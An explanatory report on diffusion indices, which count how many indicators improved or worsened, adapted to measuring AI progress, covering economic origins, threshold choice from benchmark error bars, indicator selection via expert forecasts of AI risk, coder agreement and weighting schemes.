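# Diffusion indices and directional scores: combining many AI indicators into one measure of progress

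## What a diffusion index is

A diffusion index is a statistic that summarises a group of indicators by counting how many improved, worsened or stayed the same over some period. An indicator is any quantity measured regularly, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or the yearly number of accidents. The size of each change does not affect the index. Economists developed the method around 1950 to follow the business cycle, in which an economy alternately expands and contracts, and most published diffusion indices still concern manufacturing, jobs or consumer confidence. The same count can show whether AI is advancing in many areas or only a few.

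That is hard to establish otherwise, because the indicators come in different units. Suppose an author collects a dozen of them, such as the percentage of problems a system solves on a mathematics test, the length in hours of the software jobs it can finish, its running cost in dollars, and the number of accidents in a year. Their sum would be meaningless. Moore (1961), in *The Diffusion of Business Cycles*, had the same problem with production, prices and profits, which do not add up to "a meaningful aggregate", and he knew of no established rule for weighting them. But each indicator also has a direction, which has no units. If the mathematics score rose, that indicator is improving; if accidents rose, that one is worsening; and if the running cost stayed the same, that one is unchanged.

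### From directions to a single number

The directional score puts this into figures. It is +1 for an indicator that improved over the period, 0 for one that did not change and −1 for one that worsened. (The author must first decide which direction counts as improving and how small a movement counts as no change; the next section deals with both.)

Let I, U and W be the percentages of indicators improving, unchanged and worsening, so that I + U + W = 100. There are two common ways to combine them. The net balance, B, is the percentage improving minus the percentage worsening:

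B = I − W

It runs from −100, where everything worsened, to 100, where everything improved. It is also 100 times the average directional score. The diffusion index proper, D, is the percentage improving plus half the percentage unchanged:

D = I + U/2

It runs from 0 to 100. The two carry the same information. Since U = 100 − I − W, substitution gives

D = I + (100 − I − W)/2 = 50 + (I − W)/2 = 50 + B/2

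So B = 0 corresponds to D = 50, the balance point, and a two-point change in B is a one-point change in D.

Pinto and Waddell (2022), in *Why Use a Diffusion Index?*, use an example from the business surveys of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The bank asks firms whether they have more, fewer or the same number of employees as the month before. Of 132 firms, 63 reported a rise, 44 no change and 25 a fall.

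| Measure | Calculation | Result | Balance point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share improving (I) | 63/132 | 47.7 | none |
| Net balance (B) | 63/132 − 25/132 | 28.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion index (D) | 63/132 + ½ × 44/132 | 64.4 | 50 |

The Richmond Fed publishes the net balance, rounded to 29, and calls it a diffusion index. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), an American association of purchasing managers, would publish 64 from the same answers under the same name. Confusing the two scales would be a serious error, because 29 means a healthy expansion on Richmond's scale and a collapse on ISM's. The table also shows that D can be above 50 without a majority of improvements, since fewer than half the firms were hiring. A D of exactly 50 means that rises and falls were equal in number, not necessarily that nothing moved.

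ISM publishes the net figure (B) and the index (D) side by side, so the formula is easy to check. In ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 53.3%* (2026), the report for June, 55.1 per cent of respondents had paid higher prices for raw materials, 35.7 per cent the same and 9.2 per cent lower. The net figure is +45.9 and the index is 73.0, which matches 50 + B/2. For employment, the net figure is +2.4, which should give an index of 51.2, but ISM published 49.7, below the balance point of 50. The two differ because ISM adjusts the employment index, and three others, for seasonal swings. The conversion between B and D is exact only if both come from the same unadjusted percentages.

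### Where the method comes from

Wesley Mitchell, Arthur Burns and Geoffrey Moore developed the method at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American research institute that had been studying business cycles since the 1920s. They wanted to know how widely an expansion or a contraction spreads through an economy, and they called that spread "diffusion".

In *New Facts on Business Cycles*, a reprint of a 1950 report, Burns (1961) used more than 600 American series from 1919 to 1939, including coal production, wages, interest rates and department-store sales. He marked the cyclical peaks and troughs of each series and counted it as expanding in every month between a trough and the next peak. He then plotted the percentage of series expanding and, below it, that percentage minus the percentage contracting, which is B. The percentage expanding never reached 100 or 0, even in booms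 and slumps.

Burns also kept a running total of B. He reasoned that if 80 items out of 100 rise in a month and 20 fall, and each moves by one unit, the whole has risen by 60 units. In a real economy the items don't all move by the same amount, and Burns called the curve a "highly artificial aggregate". But it traced five clear cycles, with turning points almost identical to those the Bureau had already identified by other means. For the interwar economy, at least, the direction of each item's movement was enough on its own to reconstruct the timing of the cycle.

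In his last book, which Moore summarises, Mitchell examined how 794 series typically behave over the business cycle. In the first stage of an expansion, 79 per cent of them rise. The share climbs to 84 per cent, then slips to 74 per cent in the last stage before the peak, while the economy as a whole is still growing. Immediately after the peak, it drops to 27 per cent.

This early narrowing made the count interesting in its own right. Moore reports that between June and September 1929, the share of Burns's series in contraction rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while industrial production fell by only 1 per cent and factory employment did not fall at all. The comparison makes the index look somewhat better than it should, because Burns dated the peaks and troughs years later, using the whole record. When Moore built indices that an observer could have updated month by month, they were far more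 erratic.

The half weight for unchanged indicators also goes back to this group. In *Sources and Descriptions*, a catalogue of the early indices, Moore (1961) counted each unchanged component as half expanding and half contracting.

The method is now routine. The best-known example is probably ISM's manufacturing index, the PMI, which stood at 55.4 for November 2026 (RTTNews, *U.S. Manufacturing Index Edges Slightly Lower In November*, 2026). Regional Federal Reserve banks, such as the Richmond Fed, run similar surveys, and the Conference Board, a business research group, calculates a diffusion index from the components of its index of leading economic indicators. *Understanding Diffusion Indexes* (Pinto, 2025) adds the Census Bureau, the National Association of Home Builders and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose employment index covers roughly 260 sectors.

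### Sampled respondents and chosen indicators

These indices use the same formula but count different kinds of things, which matters to anyone building one for AI.

In a business survey the units are respondents, who represent a larger population. S&P Global surveys a panel of around 600 American manufacturers, stratified by sector and workforce size to resemble the industry. ISM surveys more than 400 purchasing executives in 18 industries and, according to Haver Analytics, weights the industries by their contribution to national output. Such an index estimates a true figure, the one that a survey of every firm would give. A different panel would produce a slightly different number, and statisticians can use sampling theory to estimate how different.

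In the other case the units are indicators that an author has picked. In *Leading and Confirming Indicators of General Business Changes*, Moore recalls that Mitchell and Burns chose 21 indicators from several hundred series in 1937, and that he repeated the exercise after the war and published a new list of 21 in 1950. These lists are not random samples, and there is no larger population whose true percentage they estimate. The index therefore depends on which indicators are chosen, sometimes heavily. In October 1926, during a mild recession, 53 per cent of the series in Burns's broad collection were contracting. For the same month, Moore's table shows 81 per cent among the business indicators, which their authors had selected because they followed the cycle closely.

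An AI index is of this second kind, because no list of all the measurable aspects of AI exists from which to draw a random sample. An author can choose only from the benchmarks people thought worth building and the counts they thought worth keeping. Suppose that of twelve indicators, seven improved, three were unchanged and two worsened. Then B is 42 and D is 71. If the author adds three more programming tests, all of which improved, B rises to 53 and D to 77, even though AI has made no further progress.

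Economists can partly avoid having to justify their choice of components by starting from a total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, splits national employment into industries and counts the industries. AI capability and AI safety have no agreed total to split, so anyone building an AI index has to defend the list of components.

### Breadth and depth

The rest of this report uses "breadth" for how many indicators moved in a given direction and "depth" for how far they moved. Pinto calls these "how many" and "how much"; economists more often call them the extensive and intensive margins.

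A diffusion index might cover ten benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100, and count any movement of a point or more as a change. In the first year, nine scores rise by one point and the tenth falls by one. In the second year, two scores rise by thirty points each and the other eight stay the same.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improving / unchanged / worsening | 9 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 8 / 0 |
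| Net balance (B) | 80 | 20 |
| Diffusion index (D) | 90 | 60 |
| Average change in score | +0.8 points | +6 points |

The diffusion index D falls by a third while the average gain grows more than sevenfold, because D measures how widespread the gains are, not how large. Progress shifted from small gains on many indicators in the first year to large gains on a few in the second.

Most familiar statistics combine the number of changes with their size. Pinto and Waddell point out that when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a gain of 200,000 jobs, the figure reflects both how many firms changed their staffing and by how much. The Conference Board's leading index also reflects the size of each movement, unlike the diffusion index of its components. The leading index fell by 0.3 per cent in October 2026, although some of its components rose. A Conference Board economist quoted in RTTNews'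 *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) attributed most of the fall to building permits, then at their weakest since May 2020. A directional count would have scored building permits −1, the same as any other component that fell.

How much this loss matters depends on what drives the thing being measured, which needs a separate section to explain. But the count has an advantage in a field like AI, because it can be computed without deciding how many points on a mathematics test equal an hour of software work.

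### Three meanings of the term

Anyone who searches for "AI" and "diffusion index" together will find at least three different things.

The statistic defined above, a count of directions, is the oldest of them, and it is what the term means throughout this text.

In writing about technology, however, "diffusion" usually means adoption, or how many people, firms or countries use AI and how intensively. An adoption rate is a level, whereas D describes the direction of changes. If one firm in fifty used AI last year and one in forty does now, adoption is still low, but a diffusion index of adoption across industries would be 100 if adoption rose in every industry. A title alone, such as that of the AI Diffusion Index from the forecasting platform Metaculus, does not show which sense applies.

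The third meaning comes from econometrics. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (Stock and Watson, 2002) forecasts eight American economic series, such as industrial production and consumer prices, from as many as 215 monthly predictors. Stock and Watson rescaled each predictor to have an average of zero and a variance of one, then extracted principal components, which are weighted sums of the series that capture as much of their shared movement as possible. They called these sums diffusion indexes because the Bureau's economists had also built theirs to measure common movement across many series.

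The calculation is nevertheless different because it keeps magnitudes and estimates the weights from the data. A predictor that moves by three standard deviations contributes three times as much to a principal component as it would by moving one. In several cases, the forecasts had a mean squared error a third lower than that of the standard models Stock and Watson used for comparison. This result is evidence for factor models, but not for an index that keeps only the signs, even though the two share a name.

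## Choosing the indicators and coding their direction

Anyone building a diffusion index has to decide which indicators to include, which direction counts as progress for each, how small a change to ignore, and how far apart in time the two measurements should be. Some of these choices can change D by thirty points on the same data. They should make and record these choices before looking at the results, because afterwards it is hard not to prefer the version that fits their expectations.

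### What to count

A diffusion index cannot be calculated until someone chooses the unit. *Diffusion Indexes, Rates of Change, and Forecasting* (Moore, 1961) lists the firm, the industry, the region and the economic process as possible units. A growth rate does not depend on how the total is divided, so a 3 per cent rise in industrial production is the same whether output is grouped by firm or by region.

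Moore also compared two indices of American production for the years after the Second World War, one counting 26 industries and the other counting individual firms from the purchasing agents' survey. Both followed the same cyclical swings, but the firm-based index was notably smoother. He left the reason open. The larger number of units may be part of the reason, since each unit's bad month then has less effect on the index.

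Official statisticians also change the unit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced its employment index of 185 industries with one of 349, and added a separate index of 141 manufacturing industries (Getz and Ulmer, 1990, *Diffusion indexes*). A reading of 60 on the 349-industry index does not mean quite the same thing as a 60 on the index it replaced.

With AI benchmarks, the choice of unit can largely determine the result. Suppose an author has five coding benchmarks and one biology benchmark, and all five coding scores improve. If the unit is the benchmark, D is at least 83 whatever happens in biology. If the unit is the domain, the author averages the directional scores within each domain and then across the two domains, so biology counts for half.

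| All five coding benchmarks improve, and biology... | D, counting benchmarks | D, counting domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| improves | 100 | 100 |
| stays the same | 92 | 75 |
| worsens | 83 | 50 |

Counting domains makes half the index depend on a single biology test and its noise, but it is the better choice for someone who wants to know whether AI is advancing broadly.

The unit could also be the developer. If one company out of five improves its best system in every domain and the other four are unchanged, a domain index of the best available systems reads 100. An index of developers reads 60 (20 per cent improving plus half of the 80 per cent unchanged). Both are correct, but the first measures progress across domains and the second measures progress across developers.

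### Which indicators to include

For decades, economists have had a checklist for choosing indicators. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* gives six tests. An indicator must follow the business cycle, turn at a consistent point in it, have timing that makes economic sense, use reliably collected data, not fluctuate too much from month to month, and appear promptly. Few series pass all six tests. Quarterly series all fail on promptness, and the Board concedes that no single series is ideal.

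Reliability, smoothness and promptness can be assessed for AI indicators without much trouble, but the two tests about the cycle can't be applied because AI has no agreed record of expansions and contractions to check indicators against. There are two other reasonable ways to show that an indicator is relevant.

The author of an index should list the domains it is meant to represent and find at least one indicator for each. Starting from existing benchmarks instead gives a lopsided list. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using software tools) with the domains and skills of human work, and found that benchmarking effort was concentrated in mathematics and engineering. Of the general tests of office work it examined, GDPval had the widest coverage, reaching 48 per cent of the domains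 with 220 tasks. TheAgentCompany reached 30 per cent with 175 tasks. If no indicator can be found for a domain, the author should leave its place visibly empty, because filling it with another programming test would hide the gap.

To choose one of ten coding benchmarks that would give the index the same coverage, the author can ask how much an informed person would learn from each about the outcome that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has tried to measure this.

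In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as their outcome. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each question, and later judged a shortlist at greater length.

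The measure is called the value of information. Let U be the final outcome and c the event in the question. Learning whether c happened changes the probability of U, and the value of information is the average size of that change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of a question that would settle U.

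A very unlikely event can still score high if it would change the forecast enough. For example, one forecaster gave a probability of 0.5 per cent that, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing, but said that this event would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. For these forecasts to be consistent, the probability of extinction if the event does not happen must be about 0.05 per cent. The formula then gives 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25 per cent of the maximum.

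The team compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times more informative on average (p = 0.025). For questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The question about bank accounts and elections averaged 3.55 per cent of the maximum across eight forecasters, and without the forecaster just described the average would be about 0.5 per cent. No two questions differed significantly. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the team had picked most of the 13 interview questions for their earlier ratings, some of them by the same eight people, but had chosen the platform questions mainly for their popularity. A separate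 group of experts ranked the questions quite differently. These experts put the risk of extinction at 17 per cent on average, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25 per cent. The question they ranked second most informative for 2030 was one that the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list.

These scores are also difficult to use for a diffusion index. The superforecasters' top question asked whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. Learning the answer would be very informative, but as an indicator it would presumably read "unchanged" every year and pull D towards 50. The opposite problem is more common in AI. If everyone expects a benchmark score to rise next year, P(c) is close to 1, and learning that it did rise tells them little. The record score on a benchmark is an extreme case, because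 it can never fall. It is therefore better to rate the directional score itself, by asking how much you would learn from finding out that the indicator improved by more than its threshold this year. I expect many familiar benchmarks to rate poorly.

Choosing indicators for both coverage and informativeness works best. The author can fix the domains first, then choose for each domain the candidate indicator with the highest value of information, as judged by people who disagree about the outcome.

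### Which direction counts as improving

It is usually obvious whether a rise in an indicator should count as an improvement or a decline. The Conference Board's leading index includes new claims for unemployment benefit, which rise when the economy weakens, so the Board reverses them. In the Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes*, weekly claims fall from 337,200 in June 1997 to 305,200 in July, which counts as a rise in the component. Among AI indicators, a system's running cost and the number of accidents need the same reversal.

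Polarity also depends on what the index measures. A higher score on a test of breaking into computers counts as improvement in an index of capability, but probably as worsening in an index of safety. An author who publishes both indices can use the test in each, with opposite signs, but needs to keep the two sets of scores separate.

The direction of other indicators is open to dispute. The leading index has a component for how slowly suppliers deliver to factories. Deliveries may slow because suppliers have more orders than they can handle, which is a good sign, or because something has disrupted supply, which is a bad one. The Conference Board counts slower deliveries as positive because strong demand is the more frequent cause. In a supply crisis, the component therefore rises when it should fall.

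A simple way to find such cases is to ask several people, separately, whether learning only that an indicator had risen would make them think the situation was getting better or worse. The group should include people who disagree about AI in general. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the author can fix the indicator's polarity.

The forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues collected give a numerical version of this test. Dividing the probability of extinction given an event, P(U|c), by the overall probability of extinction, P(U), gives the factor by which the event changes the risk. An event is bad news if this factor is above 1 and good news if it is below 1.

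| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of accounts, elections or housing | × 13.4 | × 1.9 |
| By 2030, a panel of experts judges extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and cheaply | × 1.9 | × 0.8 |
| By 2070, no system is both generally capable and aligned (reliably acting as people intend) | × 0.8 | × 1.5 |

The two groups agree on the polarity of the event in the top row and disagree on the others. Between four and eight people in each group answered each question, so the disagreement may be noise. The averages can also mislead because they are arithmetic means of ratios. If one person doubles their estimate of the risk and another halves theirs, the average is × 1.25, although the two changes cancel. Counting how many people gave a ratio above 1 and how many gave one below 1 is a safer way to decide the polarity.

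McCaslin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the disagreement in the bottom row. They suggest that the superforecasters took "no aligned system" to mean that there would probably be no highly capable system at all, which would be reassuring. The experts seem to have pictured a capable system that nobody had aligned. The indicator mixes capability and alignment, just as delivery times mix demand and supply. Splitting it into one indicator for each would give both a clear direction.

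If an indicator can't be split, the author can leave it out or calculate the index twice, coding the indicator in a different direction each time. Reversing the coding of one indicator that moved changes D by 100/n points, where n is the number of indicators. With twelve indicators, that is about 8 points, enough to matter if D is near 50.

### How large a change counts

Every indicator moves a little, so the author needs a threshold below which a movement counts as no change. The Conference Board uses 0.05 per cent for every component, or 0.05 percentage points for components that are already percentages, such as an interest rate spread. Between June and July 1997, seven of the ten components of the leading index rose by more than the threshold, one counted as unchanged and two fell, so D was 75.

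The Board prints the raw figures, so it is possible to recalculate the same month with wider thresholds.

| Threshold (per cent) | Improving / unchanged / worsening | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 6 / 4 / 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 4 / 6 / 0 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 / 8 / 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 50 |

A wide enough threshold brings D to 50, because it counts every rise and fall as "unchanged". Only indicators counted as rising or falling can move D away from 50, so its distance from 50 can never exceed (100 − U)/2. D may still move away from 50 before it gets there. Here it first rose to 80, because both falling components had fallen by less than a quarter of a point and were counted as unchanged before most of the rising ones were. An author who chose the threshold after seeing the data could report anything from 50 to 80 for this month.

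It makes more sense to give each indicator its own threshold, based on its measurement error, than to use one threshold for all of them, which is convenient but ignores how noisy each indicator is. In the composite version of the leading index, which keeps magnitudes, the Conference Board weights each component by the inverse of its usual volatility. Its table for 2001 gives the money supply a weight of 0.3034 and unemployment claims 0.0240, so monthly changes in claims are typically about thirteen times as large. A change of 0.1 per cent could be meaningful for the money supply but is surely noise for claims.

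For a benchmark this is a textbook calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from all the questions that could have tested the same skill. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the best score on a test of 500 questions rises from 70 to 72 per cent. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.05 and 2.01 points. If the two systems answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.01²) = 2.87 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of 5.6 points. The 2-point rise is well within this margin, so the directional score is 0.

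Normally both systems answer the same questions, which helps, because part of the luck is then common to both. The standard error becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results, question by question. With r = 0.5, a typical figure in Miller's illustrations, the standard error falls to 2.03 points and the threshold to 4.0. The rise of 2 points is still "unchanged". To count it as an improvement, the author would need a test of about 2,000 questions, or 4,000 if the two systems answered different ones.

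Other benchmarks give similar figures. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well AI models perceive music, found by repeated sampling that 300 questions were enough to distinguish models 6 points apart, 750 were enough for 3 points, and 1,500 for 2. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items. Its five best systems gave different results on only 3.6 per cent of them, which makes comparison easier, but the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was still 3.6 points. The five systems were at most 2.8 points apart, so the test could not reliably separate them, though a leaderboard would still have ranked them from first to fifth.

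A threshold that guards against false changes will also miss some real ones, so a true rise must be larger than the threshold to be detected reliably. With a threshold of 4.0 points, a true rise of exactly 4.0 will pass only half the time, because the measured rise is as likely to be below the true one as above it. *PolyRoute* requires an 80 per cent chance of detection. In the example with 500 questions, the true rise would have to be about 5.7 points to have that chance of being scored +1.

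Miller's formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage of text. For DROP, a reading test with that structure, Miller found a standard error three times larger than the simple formula gives, so the threshold has to grow in proportion.

Even if a benchmark is treated as a fixed list of questions, so that luck in choosing them is irrelevant, the variation between runs can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models to produce their most probable output every time did not remove the variation. For an agent that solved 63.5 per cent of the tasks on average, the standard deviation between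 runs was 1.1 points. Two single runs of such an agent would have to differ by about 3.0 points to count as a change, and two averages of ten runs by about 1.0.

| Two results near 70 per cent on 500 questions | Smallest rise that counts (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Different questions | 5.6 |
| Same questions, r = 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Fixed questions, one run each | 3.0 |
| Fixed questions, average of ten runs each | 1.0 |

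The figures in the lower two rows show only that a system got better at these 500 tasks. An indicator normally represents a skill, so the figures in the upper two rows are usually the right ones to use, and a developer's claim of a 2-point gain should normally score 0.

Tests graded by an AI model need still more caution. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed that the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions add error that the usual calculation omits. In his applications, which included a safety test, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small. The correct threshold would then be two to three times the one calculated above. Keeping the same grader and instructions at both dates should remove some of this error from the measured change, while replacing the grader between them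 can by itself change the score.

### Over what interval

The threshold for counting a change has to suit the interval between comparisons. If the threshold is 4 points and a benchmark score rises by 2 points every quarter, a quarterly index will code the benchmark as unchanged in all four quarters, while a yearly index will code it as improving because the score rose by 8 points.

The Conference Board publishes one-month and six-month indices, and says the monthly ones "tend to be erratic" while the six-month ones are much more reliable. For the second half of 1997, the monthly values of D were 75, 75, 65, 60, 40 and 40, and the six-month value was 60.

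An indicator's direction over a long interval can differ from its direction in most of the shorter intervals within it. Manufacturers' orders for capital goods rose in each of the five months from July to November, then fell by a fifth in December and ended slightly below their June level. The monthly scores were five rises and one fall, but the six-month score was a fall. Adding up the monthly directions would have been misleading, because the December fall was larger than the five rises combined.

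Measuring change over a longer interval makes a diffusion index smoother but less current. Moore built an index from 153 series, counting a series as expanding in a given month if its level six months after that month was higher than its level six months before it. The index was smooth, but it was always half a year out of date because each value required data from six months later. Shorter intervals made it more current but also more erratic. As a compromise, he used short intervals for smooth series and long ones for jumpy series, so that an event such as a strike could not swing the whole index.

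He also described a method based on consecutive changes. The first monthly rise in a series counts as +1, the second in a row as +2, and so on up to +6, with negative numbers for falls. The index is the average of these counts. It is usually smoother than the simple percentage, but it often turns a month or two later because new falls take time to outweigh a long run of rises.

AI benchmark records change when a company releases a new system and stay the same between releases. Suppose there are ten indicators, each of which improves at three releases a year and never gets worse. In an average month, a quarter of them improve and the rest are unchanged, so the monthly D averages 62.5. The yearly D is 100. The underlying progress is identical, so the difference between the monthly and yearly indices comes entirely from the length of the period measured.

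For AI, the interval should be longer than the usual gap between releases, which suggests six or twelve months. The author can still update the index every month by comparing each indicator's latest value with its value a year before. But consecutive readings then share eleven of their twelve months, so three high readings in a row are little more evidence of progress than one.

### Missing and revised data

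Some indicators will be late or disappear. The Conference Board leaves out missing components by dividing by the number available that month. Counting a missing component as unchanged would be wrong, because we don't know whether it changed. Suppose that, of ten indicators, six improved, one worsened and three have not appeared. D is 86 if the three are left out and 75 if they are scored 0, as unchanged.

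Leaving out the missing indicators assumes that they resemble the others. This is often reasonable in economic statistics, where a series may be late for administrative reasons, but it can be quite wrong in AI, where a company that publishes its own test results may drop a test on which its new system did badly. D would be 60 if all three missing indicators had worsened and 90 if all three had improved. Readers can learn little from an index with a range that wide, so the author should print the number of missing indicators next to it.

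Since 2001, the Conference Board has filled in late components of its composite leading index with forecasts based on their past values. When its economists tested the method on data for 1970 to 2000, the index built this way predicted the economy better than the old one in eleven of twelve variants, though often by only a little. I would not use this method for a directional index of AI. Most benchmark scores have been rising, so almost any forecast based on past scores will be another rise, and the index would show broad progress partly because its author had assumed it.

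Sometimes a series keeps its name but starts measuring something else. When a break in method affected the business loans component of its lagging index, the Conference Board treated the change across the break as missing and carried on from the next month. The same rule suits a benchmark whose publisher corrects the questions or changes the software that runs the test. If someone retests the old system on the new version, the scores are comparable and the index can include the change.

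Revisions need a fixed routine too. The Conference Board recalculates the latest six months with every update and includes older revisions once a year. An AI index can do the same if its author keeps every value as first published, because revised data can make an index look better than it was at the time. In the Board's tests for 1989 to 2000, the leading index slightly improved forecasts of the economy when economists used the complete, revised data, but made them slightly worse when they used only the data available at the time.

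### When direction is a judgement

Some indicators worth including have no number. A person has to read documents and decide whether a country's regulation of AI got stronger, or whether companies became more open about their safety tests, so the directional score depends on who does the reading.

The author can avoid much of the disagreement by writing the rule first. *Conditional Trees* faced the same problem in turning an interviewee's general worry into a question with a definite answer. It considered several versions of each question and imagined cases in which each version would give a wrong "yes" or "no". It turned the worry about AI shutting people out of society into a list of conditions, one of which is that AI systems prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A rule for stronger regulation could require that a new legal duty has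 come into force during the year.

After that, two people should code every such indicator without seeing each other's scores, and the author should report how well they agree. A raw percentage is misleading, because coders who both choose "improving" most of the time will often agree by accident. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

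Suppose two coders agree on 16 of 20 indicators, and each scores 70 per cent as improving, 20 per cent as unchanged and 10 per cent as worsening. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.57, well below the raw agreement of 0.80. This form of kappa treats all disagreements alike, but a disagreement between improving and worsening affects D twice as much as one between improving and unchanged. Weighted kappa accounts for this difference.

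A single language model can code hundreds of indicators cheaply, but its errors are likely to be similar from one indicator to the next, so they do not average out. Messing found this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of AI models. As he used more data, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less often, because they shrank while the error common to all the judgements stayed. He recommends averaging over several models and several wordings of the instructions, after a small pilot to find out which of them matters most.

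The author can calculate D separately from each coder's scores. In the example with 20 indicators, both coders get a D of 80 because their four disagreements cancel out, so the total for each code is the same for both coders. Disagreements that all run in the same direction add up. If one coder had chosen "improving" in all four disputed cases and the other "unchanged", their values of D would have differed by 10 points.

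## Combining the scores into one number

Once every indicator has a directional score, calculating the index takes only a few additions. The standard formula weights all indicators equally and gives a fall the same weight as a rise. An author can change either weighting, and doing so sometimes reverses the result.

### Six months of the leading index

The Conference Board illustrates its method with the ten components of its leading index in the second half of 1997. It gives each component 1 point for a rise, 0.5 for no change and 0 for a fall. In July, seven components rose, one was unchanged and two fell. The total is 7.5 points out of 10, which is the D of 75 given earlier, and B is 50.

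| Component | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory working hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Unemployment claims (reversed) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Orders for consumer goods | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Slower deliveries | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Orders for capital goods | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
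| Building permits | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Share prices | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Money supply | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +6 |
| Interest rate spread | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Consumer expectations | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **D** | 75 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 40 | |
| **B** | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | −20 | −20 | |
| **Running total of B** | 50 | 100 | 130 | 150 | 130 | 110 | |

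The December column seems to contain an error. The Board codes share prices as falling, but the share index in its own table rose from 938.92 to 962.37. With that score corrected, D for December is 50, B is 0 and the running total stays at 130. The calculations below use the published codes.

The bottom row is a running total of B, which is the method Burns used for his interwar series. B measures how broad the movement was in one month, while the total measures how far rises have outnumbered falls since the start. By October there had been 26 rises and 11 falls, a surplus of 15, which is divided by the ten components and multiplied by 100 to give a total of 150. The total kept climbing from August to October because rises still outnumbered falls, although the drop in D from 75 to 60 could look like a decline. The total peaked in October and turned down in November, when B became negative.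 Moore therefore plotted running totals next to the level of production and suggested comparing B with production's rate of growth.

The last column of the table shows a weakness of the total. The money supply rose every month and contributed 60 of the final 110 points. A component that nearly always rises will push the line upwards regardless of the other components. In AI this could be true of most components, since the record score on a benchmark never falls. A running total of such records can't fall, so only changes in its slope would be informative.

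### Weights

To give indicators different weights, multiply each directional score s by a weight w and divide by the sum of the weights:

B = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

D is still 50 + B/2. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary net balance.

The fullest guide to choosing weights is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It points out that weighting all indicators equally assumes they are worth the same, and can hide the fact that nobody has worked out whether they are. Equal weighting also gives the most weight to whichever domain has the most indicators.

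One alternative is to ask experts to set the weights. In what the OECD calls budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works for up to ten or twelve indicators, but with more than that the task becomes too taxing. Another alternative is to give each domain the same weight, as in the earlier example of coding and biology.

November 1997, when four components rose and six fell, shows how much this can matter. Suppose industry experts divide 13 points among the components, giving two each to working hours, capital goods orders and deliveries, and one to each of the other seven. For the domain weights, suppose hours, both kinds of orders and deliveries form a factory domain, claims, permits and expectations form a household domain, and the other three components form a financial domain.

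| Weights, November 1997 | Weight on rising components (%) | B | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 40 | −20 | 40 |
| Experts | 54 | +8 | 54 |
| Domains | 36 | −28 | 36 |

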